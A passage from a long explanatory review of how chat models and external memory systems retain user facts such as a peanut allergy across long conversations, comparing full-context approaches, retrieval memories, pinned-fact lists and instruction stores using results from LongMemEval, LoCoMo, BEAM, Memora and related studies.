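This leaves open how length affects harder tasks. In Liu's own test with general-knowledge questions, 4,096 tokens of neutral filler lowered the same model's accuracy only from 59.1% to 57.5%, but the same amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0%. Both studies relied mostly on small models. Their results are consistent if length has little effect on simple lookups but a larger effect on tasks that require some reasoning, such as planning a menu around an allergy.

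### Competing facts

Liu also filled the context with sentences of the same form, such as codes for other things. These barely lowered accuracy unless one of them gave a second code for the river. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models tested were right 97% to 100% of the time without a second code and 25% to 52% of the time with at least one.

That drop exaggerates the effect of competition. The question is about "the secret code of the river" but doesn't specify which code counts, so a model that finds two has no basis for choosing and would score 50% by guessing between them. If a user said at turn 2 that their allergy was to peanuts and at turn 30 that it was to cashews, a careful person would ask which was right.

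Research on proactive interference avoids this ambiguity. In psychology, the term refers to older information interfering with recall of newer information. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of changing values for up to 46 categories (for example, "visual art: Braque" and later "visual art: Pollock") and asked for the latest value of each. A person could answer by finding the last entry in each category.

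The models' accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates. If a model's accuracy drops 30 points between 3 updates and 30, it drops about 30 more between 30 and 300. Each update lowers accuracy by less than the one before, but accuracy doesn't level off above zero, and many models got close to zero. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same category. Telling a model to ignore the earlier values helped only slightly.

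To rule out length as the cause, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same and changed only how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly always right when asked about two categories, but got less than 5% right when asked about 46. Length alone can't explain the drop, but the model also had to give 23 times as many answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of old values.

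Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, controlled for length and the number of competing values by giving 39 models the same kind of stream and asking for either the first value or the latest one. After 300 values per category, the models were right about the first value 25% of the time and about the latest 3%. All 39 did better overall on first values.

This bias toward first values is mildly good news for recalling an allergy that the user mentions at turn 2 and never revises, but it would hurt a user who started with a budget of $500 and later cut it to $300. Larger models were much better at recalling first values but not latest ones. The reasoning model o1 ranked first of the 39 models on first values and 35th on latest values, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well on both. Few real conversations contain 300 values for anything, and with 50 values the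 models still averaged 96% on first values.

### What an average can hide

Chattaraj and Raj also found that, across separate runs of the same test with 200 or more values per category, a model's accuracy on the latest values tended to be either above 85% or below 5%. If half of a model's runs score 90% and half score 3%, the average is about 47%, which is far from what a user would see in any single run.

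A single model can also fail suddenly as the load increases. When Wang and Sun listed all the updates for one category before starting the next, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, then dropped to almost nothing. Liu found a possible reason in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the heads that normally find the right sentence, the share of attention on that sentence could fall to about 35% with little effect on the model's answers, but below that the answers got worse quickly. Attention can therefore decline gradually without the user seeing a problem until the model fails completely.

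Averaging over many conversations smooths out such drops. Suppose that at each turn, 5% of the chatbots still respecting the allergy stop doing so and never start again. Average compliance falls smoothly to 60% after ten turns and 8% after fifty, although each chatbot that stopped went from full compliance to none in one turn.

Now suppose that 15% of the chatbots that are ignoring the allergy start respecting it again at each turn, perhaps because the talk returns to food. If p is the share that respect it, then

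change in p = 0.15 − 0.20 × p

This has the same form as the equation Dongre and colleagues used and settles at 0.15/0.20, or 75%. The average therefore levels off above zero only if lapses are temporary. A model can recover from a lapse while the fact is still in its context window, but usually not after a summary has dropped the fact.

To tell these cases apart, researchers have to follow individual conversations and record when each first fails. The usual method is survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It estimates the risk of failure at each turn among conversations that haven't failed yet. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applied it to models under adversarial questioning and found that an abrupt change from one prompt to the next sharply raised the immediate risk of an inconsistent answer.

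In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), models played characters who had to keep waiting before they could eat. GPT-4o-mini's risk of giving in stayed low throughout. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly failed in the first two or three simulated minutes, and Llama-3.1-8B had a second wave of failures near the end. The test measures self-control more than memory, but it shows that models can fail at very different times.

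### An experiment that varies each cause separately

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) calls for experiments that vary length and the type of distractor independently. The cooking conversation would also need the number of turns to vary, with three levels of each:

| What varies | Levels |
|---|---|
| Turns between the allergy and the menu request | 10, 50, 200 |
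| Tokens between them | 10,000, 50,000, 200,000 |
| Remarks about other people's allergies | 0, 1, 5 |

Researchers would test all 27 combinations. These include 200 turns in 10,000 tokens, with messages of about 50 tokens each, as in a quick chat, and 10 turns in 200,000 tokens, where the user pastes in long documents. The filler should be ordinary conversation, since blank space and masked text can themselves hurt the model's performance.

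The competing remarks should leave no doubt about the right answer. "My nephew can't eat eggs" meets this requirement if the menu is for the user alone. A change to the user's own allergy needs a separate test with explicit wording, such as "the doctor says it's cashews, not peanuts".

In the first round, every model would receive the same prewritten replies, so its own mistakes couldn't affect the result. In the second, each model would write its own replies. The researchers could also put the whole transcript into a single message, as *KnowMT-Bench* (2025) did with its conversations, to see whether dividing the same text into turns makes a difference.

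They would ask for the Thai menu at several points, each time in a separate copy of the conversation, to detect sudden failures and recoveries.

The experiment could be fairly small, with 48 conversations for each combination and 1,296 in all. Each level of each cause would have 432 conversations, about as many as the earlier experiment on length would use per level, so it could detect an equally small drop. Testing whether the causes make each other worse, such as whether mentioning a nephew's egg allergy does more harm in a longer text, would take several times as many conversations.

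## Does a longer context window remove the need for a separate memory?

GPT-6 Astra's context window could hold about a hundred conversations as long as the one about cooking, so a developer might skip external memory and send the model everything the user has ever said. Sending the full transcript guarantees that the remark about the allergy reaches the model. On this view, a memory system only adds ways to lose the remark, because it replaces the user's words with notes and then has to find the right note.

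Developers who favor external memory reply that any window eventually fills up, that a long transcript adds to the cost of every response, and that the window is empty when the user starts a new conversation. Software can address the last problem by saving old conversations and sending them again, but the saved text keeps growing, which brings back the problems of space and cost.

MemGPT, a 2023 system, moved facts between the context window and outside storage. It borrowed this approach from operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk so that programs can use more than the fast memory holds. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) compared MemGPT's successor, Letta, with other systems under the same conditions.

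### From the remark at turn 2 to the menu at turn 60

Many memory systems handle a remark in five steps, and each step can fail.

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | A model reads turn 2 and writes the note "The user is allergic to peanuts" | It notes only that the user wanted a quick lunch |
| Store | The software saves the note with its date | It saves the nephew's egg allergy as the user's own |
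| Update | When the user says the allergy is to cashews after all, the software replaces the note | It keeps the old note, or both |
| Fetch | The request for a Thai menu brings back the note about peanuts | It brings back notes about spicy food and Saturdays |
| Insert | The software adds the note to the context, and the model leaves out the satay | The model receives the note but doesn't apply it |

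Extracting notes from a conversation discards much of its text. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, tested a setup built on Mem0, an open-source memory system, with the small model GPT-5-nano writing the notes. The setup reduced histories of about 100,000 tokens to roughly 3,000. One user had visited two museums a week apart, but the retrieved note recorded only that the user liked art-themed day trips. When asked how many days had passed between the visits, the system answered zero. An allergy is more obviously worth recording than the date of a museum visit, but less so if the user says only that satay once put them in hospital.

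Updates fail too. Another user in the same tests went from two yoga classes a week to three, but the system still answered two. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, examined 33,902 of Mem0's decisions about what to write and found that only 1.9% changed or deleted an existing note. When they stopped it from changing or deleting anything, its accuracy rose from 67.4% to 69.4%. But facts rarely change in the test they used, so a user with a new diagnosis might still be worse off without updates.

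To fetch a note, the software usually compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A common measure of how close two embeddings a and b are is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for their size. Texts with similar meanings score close to 1. Suppose the software fetches the three closest notes, and the request "Plan a Thai dinner menu for Saturday" gets these invented scores:

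| Saved note | Similarity |
|---|---|
| The user likes very hot food | 0.48 |
| The user is planning a birthday dinner for a nephew | 0.45 |
| The user wants recipe quantities in grams | 0.41 |
| The user is allergic to peanuts | 0.33 |

The allergy note comes fourth, so the model never receives the word "peanut", and the menu may include satay even though every earlier step worked. The memory systems in the macaron study mostly failed in this way. Fetching more notes would help here, but a user with thousands of notes could have dozens that resemble a dinner request more closely than the allergy note does.

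Small error rates also add up. If each of the five steps works 95% of the time and the failures are independent, the allergy affects the menu only 77% of the time.

### Tests in which the whole history fits

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test that Chroma later used to compare full histories with short excerpts. The test has 500 questions covering five abilities: finding a detail, combining details from several conversations, reasoning about dates, using the latest version of a fact, and declining to answer when the user never gave the information. The standard version puts about 115,000 tokens of chat history before each question, and a longer version puts about 1.5 million. The user reveals many of the facts in passing, for instance by mentioning a new car while asking for help with car insurance.

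GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the questions correctly when given only the relevant conversations and 60.6% when given the full history. This gap is the main argument against relying on the context window, because a good memory system would supply something close to just the relevant conversations.

The other widely used test is LoCoMo, which Adyasha Maharana and colleagues published in 2024. Its public version has ten long conversations between two people and 1,986 questions, of which most researchers use 1,540. Three studies from 2026 tested full histories and memory systems on both LongMemEval and LoCoMo. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

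| Test | Study | Model that answers | Full history | Mem0 | Best memory system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit | GPT-5-mini | 82.4 | 49.0 | – |
| LongMemEval | Bao and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | 65.6 | 66.4 | 87.5 |
| LongMemEval | Goel and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.0 | 71.0 | 73.2 |
| LoCoMo | Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit | GPT-5-mini | 92.9 | 57.7 | – |
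| LoCoMo | Bao and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | 80.6 | 64.2 | 93.7 |
| LoCoMo | Goel and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.8 | 81.2 | 89.4 |

On LongMemEval, the full history beat Mem0 by 33 points in Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's study but lost to it by 20 in Goel and colleagues' study. Much of the difference probably comes from how well the answering model reads long text. When Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit gave the same full histories to gpt-oss-120b, it scored 48.2%, 34 points below GPT-5-mini. Goel and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with its reasoning switched off, which may explain its poor score. They also capped the history it received, so it may have missed the beginning of some conversations.

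How the memory system is set up also matters. Mem0's LongMemEval score ranges from 49% to 71% in the table, and Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit used one of the smallest available models to write its notes.

The best systems in the last column all give the model the original text. The highest-scoring system in the study by Bao and colleagues is their own deliberately simple form of retrieval-augmented generation. It cuts the transcript into overlapping passages of 256 tokens, finds the 128 closest to the question, has a second model pick the best 15, and passes those on word for word. It has no extraction or updating step. When the researchers added extracted facts to this design, its score on another set of memory tests fell from 48.3% to 28.7%.

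The two top-scoring systems in Goel and colleagues' comparison, HippoRAG and their own MilaMem, also return passages as the user wrote them. Wu and colleagues had already found that replacing the original exchanges with extracted facts lowered accuracy overall, though it helped with questions that combined several conversations. So the argument that memory adds errors is strong against systems that rewrite what the user said, but much weaker against those that search the original words.

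### Why published LoCoMo scores disagree

LoCoMo is a poor test of whether a model needs external memory. Its conversations average about 16,000 tokens, and six copies of even the longest would fit in GPT-4o's context window. Uddin and colleagues calculate that 94% of its questions need evidence from at most two sessions. The conversations also differ from typical chatbot use because the speakers are talking to each other rather than asking an assistant for help.

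The reference answers and the grading also have problems. For *LazyMem* (2026), three people checked 3,768 grades that an automatic judge had given to answers from 12 methods. The judge was wrong 294 times, and 293 of those times it had rejected a correct answer. The checkers also found mistakes in the reference answers to 19 of the 314 questions, or about 6%. *Mnemosyne* (2025) reports similar faults, including a defensible answer of "Mechanical Engineering" that the judge marked wrong.

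Researchers don't agree on how to grade answers. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) scored the same answers in two ways, by counting the words they shared with the reference answer and by asking a model to judge whether they were right. The two scores differed by 27.5 points. According to *Synthius-Mem* (2026), Mem0's judge is told to be generous, another system's judge uses a five-point scale, and the instructions for a third are unpublished.

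Companies and research groups nevertheless use LoCoMo to rank their products. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) puts its own system first with 93.6%, just ahead of Mem0 with 92.5%. Tests by people outside Mem0 give it much lower scores:

| Source | Mem0's score on LoCoMo |
|---|---|
| *Agent Zero Memory* | 92.5 |
| Goel and colleagues | 81.2 |
| Bao and colleagues, in their check of its updates | 67.4 |
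| Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit | 57.7 |

These figures come from different models and judges, and the lowest includes the 446 questions that most researchers leave out, so the differences between them don't prove that any figure is false, but they do show that a one-point lead isn't meaningful. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) reports that several people who ran Mem0's open-source version of the test could not reproduce the published scores. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) notes that Letta's developers have publicly questioned how others set up and interpret LoCoMo, and argues that many of LoCoMo's questions test reasoning more than memory. Most of LoCoMo's critics had a memory system or a rival test of their own to promote, but anyone can check the faulty reference answers.

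### Conversations too long for the window

*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAM, a test in which the conversation history can't always fit in the context window. It has 2,000 questions about 100 artificial conversations, each with one user, a continuous story and a length of 100,000 to 10 million tokens. The questions cover ten abilities, including recalling a detail, following an earlier instruction and respecting a preference.

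The same researchers built a memory system called LIGHT, which gives the model three things: passages found by searching the full conversation, the most recent turns, and the relevant parts of a scratchpad. A model adds important facts to the scratchpad after each exchange. Once the scratchpad passes 30,000 tokens, another model condenses it to 15,000, so LIGHT includes a form of compaction.

The table gives average scores out of 100 for Llama-4-Maverick, an open model from Meta. In the last row, the "full history" is only the most recent part that the model could take in.

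| Tokens in the conversation | Full history | Plain search | LIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 24.0 | 32.3 | 35.8 |
| 500,000 | 28.3 | 33.0 | 35.9 |
| 1 million | 25.9 | 30.7 | 33.6 |
| 10 million | 10.4 | 24.9 | 26.6 |

Memory seems to help at every length, but part of that advantage comes from recognizing when the user never mentioned something, which has little to do with remembering. When asked about such things at a million tokens, Llama correctly said they hadn't been mentioned 22% of the time with the full history and 74% with plain search, perhaps because it's easier to notice that an answer is missing from five short passages. Over the other nine abilities, the full history and plain search both score about 26, while LIGHT scores 33.

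Llama recalled single details from a million tokens best with the full history, scoring 48.9, compared with 47.4 with LIGHT and 43.1 with plain search. It also followed earlier instructions slightly better with the full history than with LIGHT. GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model, scored 15.3 on details with the full history and 39.9 with plain search. At 10 million tokens, Llama's score for details fell to 7.5 with the part of the history that fitted in its context window, compared with 37.5 with plain search. A model that reads long text fairly well may therefore need no help recalling details until the history exceeds its context window.

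These models date from 2025 or earlier. The newest results, from November 2026, are by Goel and colleagues, who counted an answer as correct if it earned at least half the available credit. With the history in its context, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 50.8% at 100,000 tokens and 29.9% at a million. With HippoRAG, it scored 61.3% and 59.7% at the same lengths.

That drop without HippoRAG is weak evidence about long windows. The model used about 122,000 tokens per question whether the conversation had 500,000 tokens or a million, so most of the text never reached it. The result shows what happens when software keeps only recent messages, and it comes from one run of each system. Nobody has yet published a BEAM score for a model like GPT-6 Astra with the whole million-token conversation in its window.

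### Facts that change over weeks and months

A memory that keeps everything a user says will also keep facts that are no longer true. Memora, a test by Uddin and colleagues, simulates ten users who talk to a chatbot for a week, a month or three months and often revise or withdraw what they have said. Over three months, each user has about 2,000 conversations.

The scoring penalizes outdated facts. If P is the share of the required current facts that appear in a reply, and F is the share of outdated facts that it correctly leaves out, then

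score = P − λ × (1 − F)

where λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the number of facts of both kinds, and the score can't fall below zero. Suppose a reply should include three current facts and leave out one outdated fact, so λ is 1/4. A reply that has two of the current facts but also the outdated one scores 0.67 − 0.25, or 0.42.

In the table, the language models read as much of the history as would fit in their context windows. The memory systems all used GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, to write their answers. Scores are out of 100.

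| System | Remembering, one week | Remembering, three months | Recommending, one week | Recommending, three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.3 | 23.4 | 54.8 | 53.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.5 | 21.3 | 43.6 | 44.0 |
| A-Mem | 71.8 | 40.8 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Mem0 | 40.4 | 19.9 | 52.6 | 38.5 |
| MemoBase | 43.6 | 15.2 | 68.9 | 45.6 |

A-Mem was far better at remembering than either language model, even with a weaker model writing its answers. But all three memory systems became much worse at remembering by the end of three months, and Mem0 and MemoBase ended up worse than both language models. The language models held steady on recommendations, which have to suit the user's current tastes.

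Outdated facts account for part of the decline. Across the six memory systems in the study, the penalty for using them grew from 18 points in the one-week test to 30 in the three-month test, out of a possible 300 over three kinds of task. The penalty shrank for language models because the old remarks no longer fitted in the context window. Of 25 failed recommendations the researchers examined from the best memory system, 16 came from a preference the user had since dropped.

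A change can also affect facts that the user doesn't mention again. If one dinner guest cancels and another takes the seat, the list of foods to avoid changes even though nobody has restated it. Bao and colleagues' MEME test includes questions of this kind. With the full history, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 48.2% of them right, while no memory system got more than 9.2%. The same model got 82.3% right when the researchers gave it just the remarks it needed, so the memory systems had evidently failed to retrieve those remarks together.

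Across all of MEME, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 20 points higher with the full history than with plain search, while GPT-4o-mini scored 10 points lower. On questions that only required recalling a fact, DeepSeek scored 97% with the full history and 100% with plain search. A capable model gains most from the full history when it has to combine several remarks.

Deleting a fact is harder than adding one. Goel and colleagues had users ask for something to be forgotten, then checked whether it still came up. MilaMem succeeded on 47% of requests and Letta on 19%. The other systems succeeded on none, in some cases because they have no way to act on a request in everyday language.

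### What each approach costs

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit compared costs with two simple sums for N questions about the same history:

full history = first question + (N − 1) × each later question

memory = writing the notes + N × each question

With a history of about 100,000 tokens, the first question to GPT-5-mini cost 2.65 cents. Each later question cost 0.36 cents, because OpenAI gives a 90% discount on text it has recently processed. Writing the notes cost about 4.4 cents, and each question answered from them cost 0.13 cents.

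| Questions | Full history (cents) | Memory (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 4.50 |
| 5 | 4.08 | 5.02 |
| 10 | 5.88 | 5.68 |
| 20 | 9.47 | 7.00 |

A separate memory becomes cheaper than a long context at around ten questions. But the discount for reusing earlier text applies only while the server still holds that text, so a user who comes back the next morning may have to pay the full price again. If that happened with every question, memory would be cheaper from the second question on.

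After twenty questions, the memory system had saved about two and a half cents but answered far fewer questions correctly. For one person asking about an allergy, the saving isn't worth the lost accuracy. It could be for a company with millions of users, or for anyone using a more expensive model.

Memory systems also take time to write their notes. On LongMemEval, where each question comes with a new history, Goel and colleagues measured 813 seconds of processing per question for Mem0, compared with less than 3 seconds for sending the history directly. On LoCoMo, where many questions share one conversation, the difference was about one second.

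### A store that looks facts up by name

Zahn and Chana propose a memory that looks up facts by subject and relation instead of searching by similarity. Each fact has a subject, a relation and a value, such as "user", "allergic to" and "peanuts", along with a record of where it came from. The software turns the subject and relation into a fixed code and saves the fact under it. When a question arrives, a small model identifies its subject and relation, and the software retrieves the entry saved under their code.

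The store returned the correct answer to every question about the invented drug measurements from the earlier tests, even with 10,000 facts, too many to fit in Claude Sonnet 4.5's context window. Plain search did equally well at every size. The store did better only on groups of almost identical documents, where search by similarity picked the right one 20% of the time.

With 7,000 facts, answering a question cost 57 cents with all of them in the context window and about 0.2 cents with the store, which Zahn and Chana describe as 252 times cheaper. The 57 cents matches Claude's full price for that much text. With the 90% discount for repeated text, the store would be about 25 times cheaper. Entering facts in the store costs another 36 cents per thousand.

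When the researchers worded questions in unusual ways, 20% of the lookups failed because the small model chose a relation that didn't match the saved one. Lookups would probably fail more often in conversation than with drug data, since people can describe an allergy in many ways. "Plan a Thai dinner menu" is harder still because it names neither the user nor an allergy, so the software would look up the right entry only if a developer had told it to check allergies before planning any meal. Zahn and Chana may have a commercial interest in the store they tested, since they designed it and the paper's contact address is at Coretx, not a university. The tests were also small, with 20 or 30 questions at most of the sizes tested.

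### When to use which

ChatGPT and Claude now carry preferences and past conversations from one session to the next, as Goel and colleagues note, but there is little independent evidence of how well they do it. Wu and colleagues tested ChatGPT by hand in August 2024, when it kept a list of facts about each user. After three to six short conversations, it answered 57.7% of 97 questions correctly with GPT-4o. The same model scored 91.8% when given the conversations directly. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts as the chat went on. The result is more than two years old, and the newer comparisons test memory systems made for developers, not the ones built into ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

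For the sixty-turn cooking conversation, the full transcript is clearly the better choice. It takes up 10,000 tokens, costs less than half a cent per reply with GPT-5-mini, and the software doesn't have to select which remarks matter for a Thai menu. A user who had a conversation of that length every day would fill GPT-6 Astra's window in about three and a half months, and the free version of ChatGPT's 27,000-token window on the third day. Once a window is full, the software has to leave something out.

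Whether a longer context window removes the need for a separate memory depends partly on the model. A model that handles long text well can do without external memory as long as the history fits and the cost is acceptable, particularly when the user's facts change or depend on each other. A weaker model may do better with a few relevant passages, even when the whole history would fit.

Software can also combine the two by sending the current conversation in full and searching the original text of older ones. This avoids the errors that come from rewriting what the user said, but the search can still miss a remark about peanuts when the user asks for a Thai menu, because the request doesn't resemble the remark. It is safer not to depend on search for a fact that could put someone in hospital if missed.

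## Do reminders and pinned facts work, and what happens when the fact changes?

Software can keep the peanut allergy in a short list and give the model that list at every turn, instead of searching for the allergy. Each entry in the list is called a pinned fact. The model still receives the word "peanuts" at turn 60, even if a summary drops the remark from turn 2 or a search for Thai food misses it.

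A pinned fact can become stale, meaning that the user has since corrected or withdrawn it. In a full transcript, the correction comes after the original remark, so the model receives both. A pinned list may contain only the original fact, repeated at every turn as though it were still true.

### A list compiled by a small model

Wang and colleagues, who measured how often compaction drops a user's rules, also tested a way to keep them. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, checks each user message as it arrives for instructions that should last. Its prompt tells it to keep an instruction only if it would clearly still apply when the user asks an unrelated question several turns later. The model adds a one-sentence version of each such instruction to a list, with a short quotation from the message as evidence. The software attaches the list to the summary whenever it compacts the conversation.

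The small model skips all of the chatbot's replies except the latest, which it uses to interpret phrases such as "do that going forward". Skipping the others keeps it fast. For 100,000 tokens of text, it took 0.03 seconds with one user message and 12.93 seconds with about 257.

The table gives averages over several compaction methods, in percent. For compliance, gpt-oss-120b again chose between two answers.

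| Transcripts | Rules kept in the summary | Rules kept in the list | Compliance with the summary alone | Compliance with the summary and list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6 | 93.7 | 54.4 | 96.2 |
| Web research | 5.4 | 95.1 | 53.7 | 96.3 |
| Chat | 1.1 | 90.3 | 53.9 | 93.4 |

The model chose the right answer 46% to 51% of the time without receiving the rule, so the summary alone barely helped. With the list, compliance was within about two percentage points of the rate when the researchers placed the exact rule after the summary.

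The list was least reliable for rules about actions, such as not sending emails on the user's behalf. It kept 88% of these on average and 83% in chat, compared with 97% of preferences. An agent that loses such a rule can do damage that is hard to undo.

The compliance test also put the request directly after the list. If the software adds the list only at compaction, the list will be further from the latest request with each new message. Inserting it at every turn would avoid this. Neither retention nor compliance measures how often the small model saves something the user meant for one reply only, such as "keep this one short".

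The model might leave the peanut allergy off the list, because it is instructed to omit doubtful cases and background facts that don't imply a rule for the chatbot. An allergy implies a rule, at least for meals, but the model might still classify it as doubtful. All 15 rules in the experiment were explicit instructions, so "never suggest anything with peanuts" would be safer wording than "I'm allergic to peanuts".

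### Restating the rule at every turn

Zhu and Yuan tested a more thorough method, Structured State Anchoring, on conversations from which nothing had been deleted. The software shows the model a list of the active rules at each turn, and rewrites each rule in a form the software can check, such as a maximum price. It then checks the model's reply and, if the reply breaks a rule, has the model try again, up to twice.

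These are the percentages of replies at turn 12 that obeyed the rule and handled the request properly:

| Model | No help | One reminder of the rule | Full method | Extra tokens for the full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0 | 97.6 | 99.2 | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96.0 | 97.6 | 98.4 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0 | 92.0 | 96.0 | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0 | 65.6 | 78.4 | 47% |

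Models that fail more often need more retries, which is why Gemini 3.1 Pro used the most extra tokens. Its average response time also rose from 1.8 to 3.8 seconds.

Zhu and Yuan report that restating the rules alone recovered 62% of the lost compliance and used 13% more tokens and 8% more time. Rewriting the rules recovered another 14%, and checking the replies recovered the last 24%. These figures are probably shares of the total improvement, since they add up to 100% but Gemini still failed more than a fifth of its tests with the full method. If so, restating the rules alone would account for about 15 of the 24 points Gemini gained.

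Either way, restating the facts takes only about 240 tokens, or 13% of the roughly 1,800 tokens the conversations used. That would add little to the 10,000-token cooking conversation, provided the software keeps a single copy of the list instead of adding a new one every turn.

A real list would also contain more than one rule. In a small separate test without the list, the models had to follow two rules at once and did so in 26 of 34 replies. Gemini failed all five of its attempts, and the other six models followed both rules in 26 of 29.

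### When the list is out of date

Zhu and Yuan also tested what happens when the user cancels or changes a rule. They gave each of the seven models five such conversations in three versions.

| What the model received | Followed the old rule | Handled the change correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 1 of 35 | 33 of 35 |
| The conversation and an outdated list | 26 of 35 | 7 of 35 |
| The conversation and an updated list | 0 of 35 | 34 of 35 |

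In one conversation, the user asked for every answer to end with "END" and later changed this to "DONE". With the outdated list, the model went back to "END". The sample is small, so the true rate for outdated lists could be from about 58% to 86%, but the difference from 1 in 35 is far too large to be due to chance.

It was somewhat reasonable for the models to follow the list, because the software presented it as the rules currently in force. Putting a date next to each rule might help the models detect that the user had said something newer, but the test did not include a version with dates.

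The full method raised GPT-5.4's score by 3.2 points when the rule still held, while an outdated list lowered the seven models' scores by 74 points on average. If forgetting a current rule is as bad as following an outdated one, then as a rough estimate, a list does GPT-5.4 more harm than good once it is out of date in more than about 4% of cases. For Gemini, which gained far more from the method, the limit is about 25%. The case for a list is stronger after compaction, where Wang and colleagues found a gain of about 40 points.

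Leaving a real allergy off the list could put someone in hospital, so it is a worse mistake than keeping one the user has ruled out, which only means they miss a dish such as satay.

The zero in the last row also depends on the researchers supplying the updated list themselves, so it doesn't show that software can notice when a user changes a rule and correct the list. The small model that Wang and colleagues used only adds entries to its list, and they describe no step for removing them.

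### Storing instructions apart from the dialogue

*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) separates instructions from ordinary conversation in the model's input. Despite the name, the design doesn't change how the model calculates attention.

A very small classifier, helped by some keyword rules, looks for instructions meant for all later replies. The software puts these at the start of the model's input every time, in the user's own words. It then compares the new request with each of the chatbot's earlier replies, and handles each exchange according to their similarity:

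| Similarity | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | The user's message and the reply in full |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | The user's message in full and the reply compressed into eight lists of numbers |
| Below 0.5 | Nothing from that exchange |

In conversations of more than 60 turns, the design raised Mistral-7B's quality score from 6.32 to 7.36 out of 10. It also cut the average response time from 27.3 to 9.4 seconds. It had no advantage in two-turn conversations.

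On a separate test of following earlier instructions, apparently also scored out of 10, the model got 5.76 with the full history and 8.18 with the new design. When the researchers kept the similarity search but removed the separate store of instructions, the score fell to 1.95. A rule such as "start all responses with O" doesn't resemble any of the later questions, so the search never finds it. This is the best evidence among these designs that instructions shouldn't depend on search.

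Part of the improvement came from removing the model's own text. A version that simply discarded all of the model's earlier replies scored 7.89, nearly as high as the full design.

In a test of 418 messages, the classifier caught 89% of the lasting instructions, but only 62% of the messages it flagged were lasting instructions. The researchers consider this a reasonable balance because leaving out all the true instructions cut the adherence score to about 2, while adding one ordinary message to the store only lowered it to about 7.7. But the store never shrinks, so a long conversation could add dozens of entries that don't belong. A withdrawn instruction left in the store is also likely to do more harm than a stray question.

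An earlier version of the paper, *Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), described the design's adherence as "near-perfect", which overstates a score of 8.18. It also attributed the problem to ordinary attention giving every token equal weight, which attention does not do. The 2026 version drops both claims and adds tests with two more models and with role-playing in Chinese and English. None of the models has more than 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much a current commercial chatbot would gain from the design.

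The design would probably not protect the user in the cooking conversation. The classifier's prompt defines a lasting instruction as a directive about things such as style, format, length or language, so the classifier would most likely treat the allergy as ordinary conversation. The search compares requests with the chatbot's replies, not the user's messages, so whether the remark reached the model at turn 60 would then depend on how closely the menu request resembled the chatbot's lunch suggestion.

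### Copying the remark before answering

In *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking*, Pang, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write its own reminders. Before it answers, the model copies the relevant earlier turns word for word into its reasoning. In their example, a customer asks whether a membership discount applies to a booking. The model copies the turns that mention the customer's membership tier, the price of $180 and the branch, then works out the answer. This puts the copied text near the end of the context, and the software doesn't have to maintain a list.

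The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples written by a larger model, then rewarded it for good answers and for copying the right turns. The reward for copying was

reward = 2.5 × (turns both needed and copied) / (turns needed or copied) − 1.25

Suppose the Thai menu depends only on turn 2. A model that copies just that turn gets a reward of 1.25. If it also copies a turn about the dishwasher, only half of the copied turns are relevant and the reward falls to 0. If it copies only the dishwasher turn, the reward is −1.25. The model therefore learns not to copy everything as a precaution.

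On questions about conversations of 8 to 32 turns, the trained model scored 78.4 for how closely its answers matched the correct ones, compared with 75.0 for the best of six other methods. The trained model took 9.1 seconds per answer, while the others took at least 10.5. Pang and colleagues also turned the idea into a prompt for three commercial models of the time, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In conversations of 24 turns or more, the prompt raised accuracy by only 1.7 to 2.7 points, so most of the benefit may require training.

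As conversations grew longer, the model more often failed to copy a turn it needed. These cases made up 23.5% of its errors at 8 turns and 35.9% at 32. Even at 32 turns, the largest group of errors (38.8%) came from cases where the model copied the right turns but still answered incorrectly.

The choice of training conversations makes the method less promising for the allergy. Each conversation had to contain at least one question and one earlier remark for which

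0.6 × similarity + 0.4 × exp(−0.15 × distance in turns) > 0.6

A remark's similarity to the question had to be above 0.85 if it was ten turns back and above 0.99 if it was thirty turns back, which practically requires the same words. The rule favored conversations in which the useful remark was either recent or very similar to the question. "I'm allergic to peanuts" and "Plan a Thai dinner menu", 58 turns apart, would not have qualified. The model may have learned some harder connections from other turns in the same conversations, but the rule did not ensure it.

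### Letting unused facts fade

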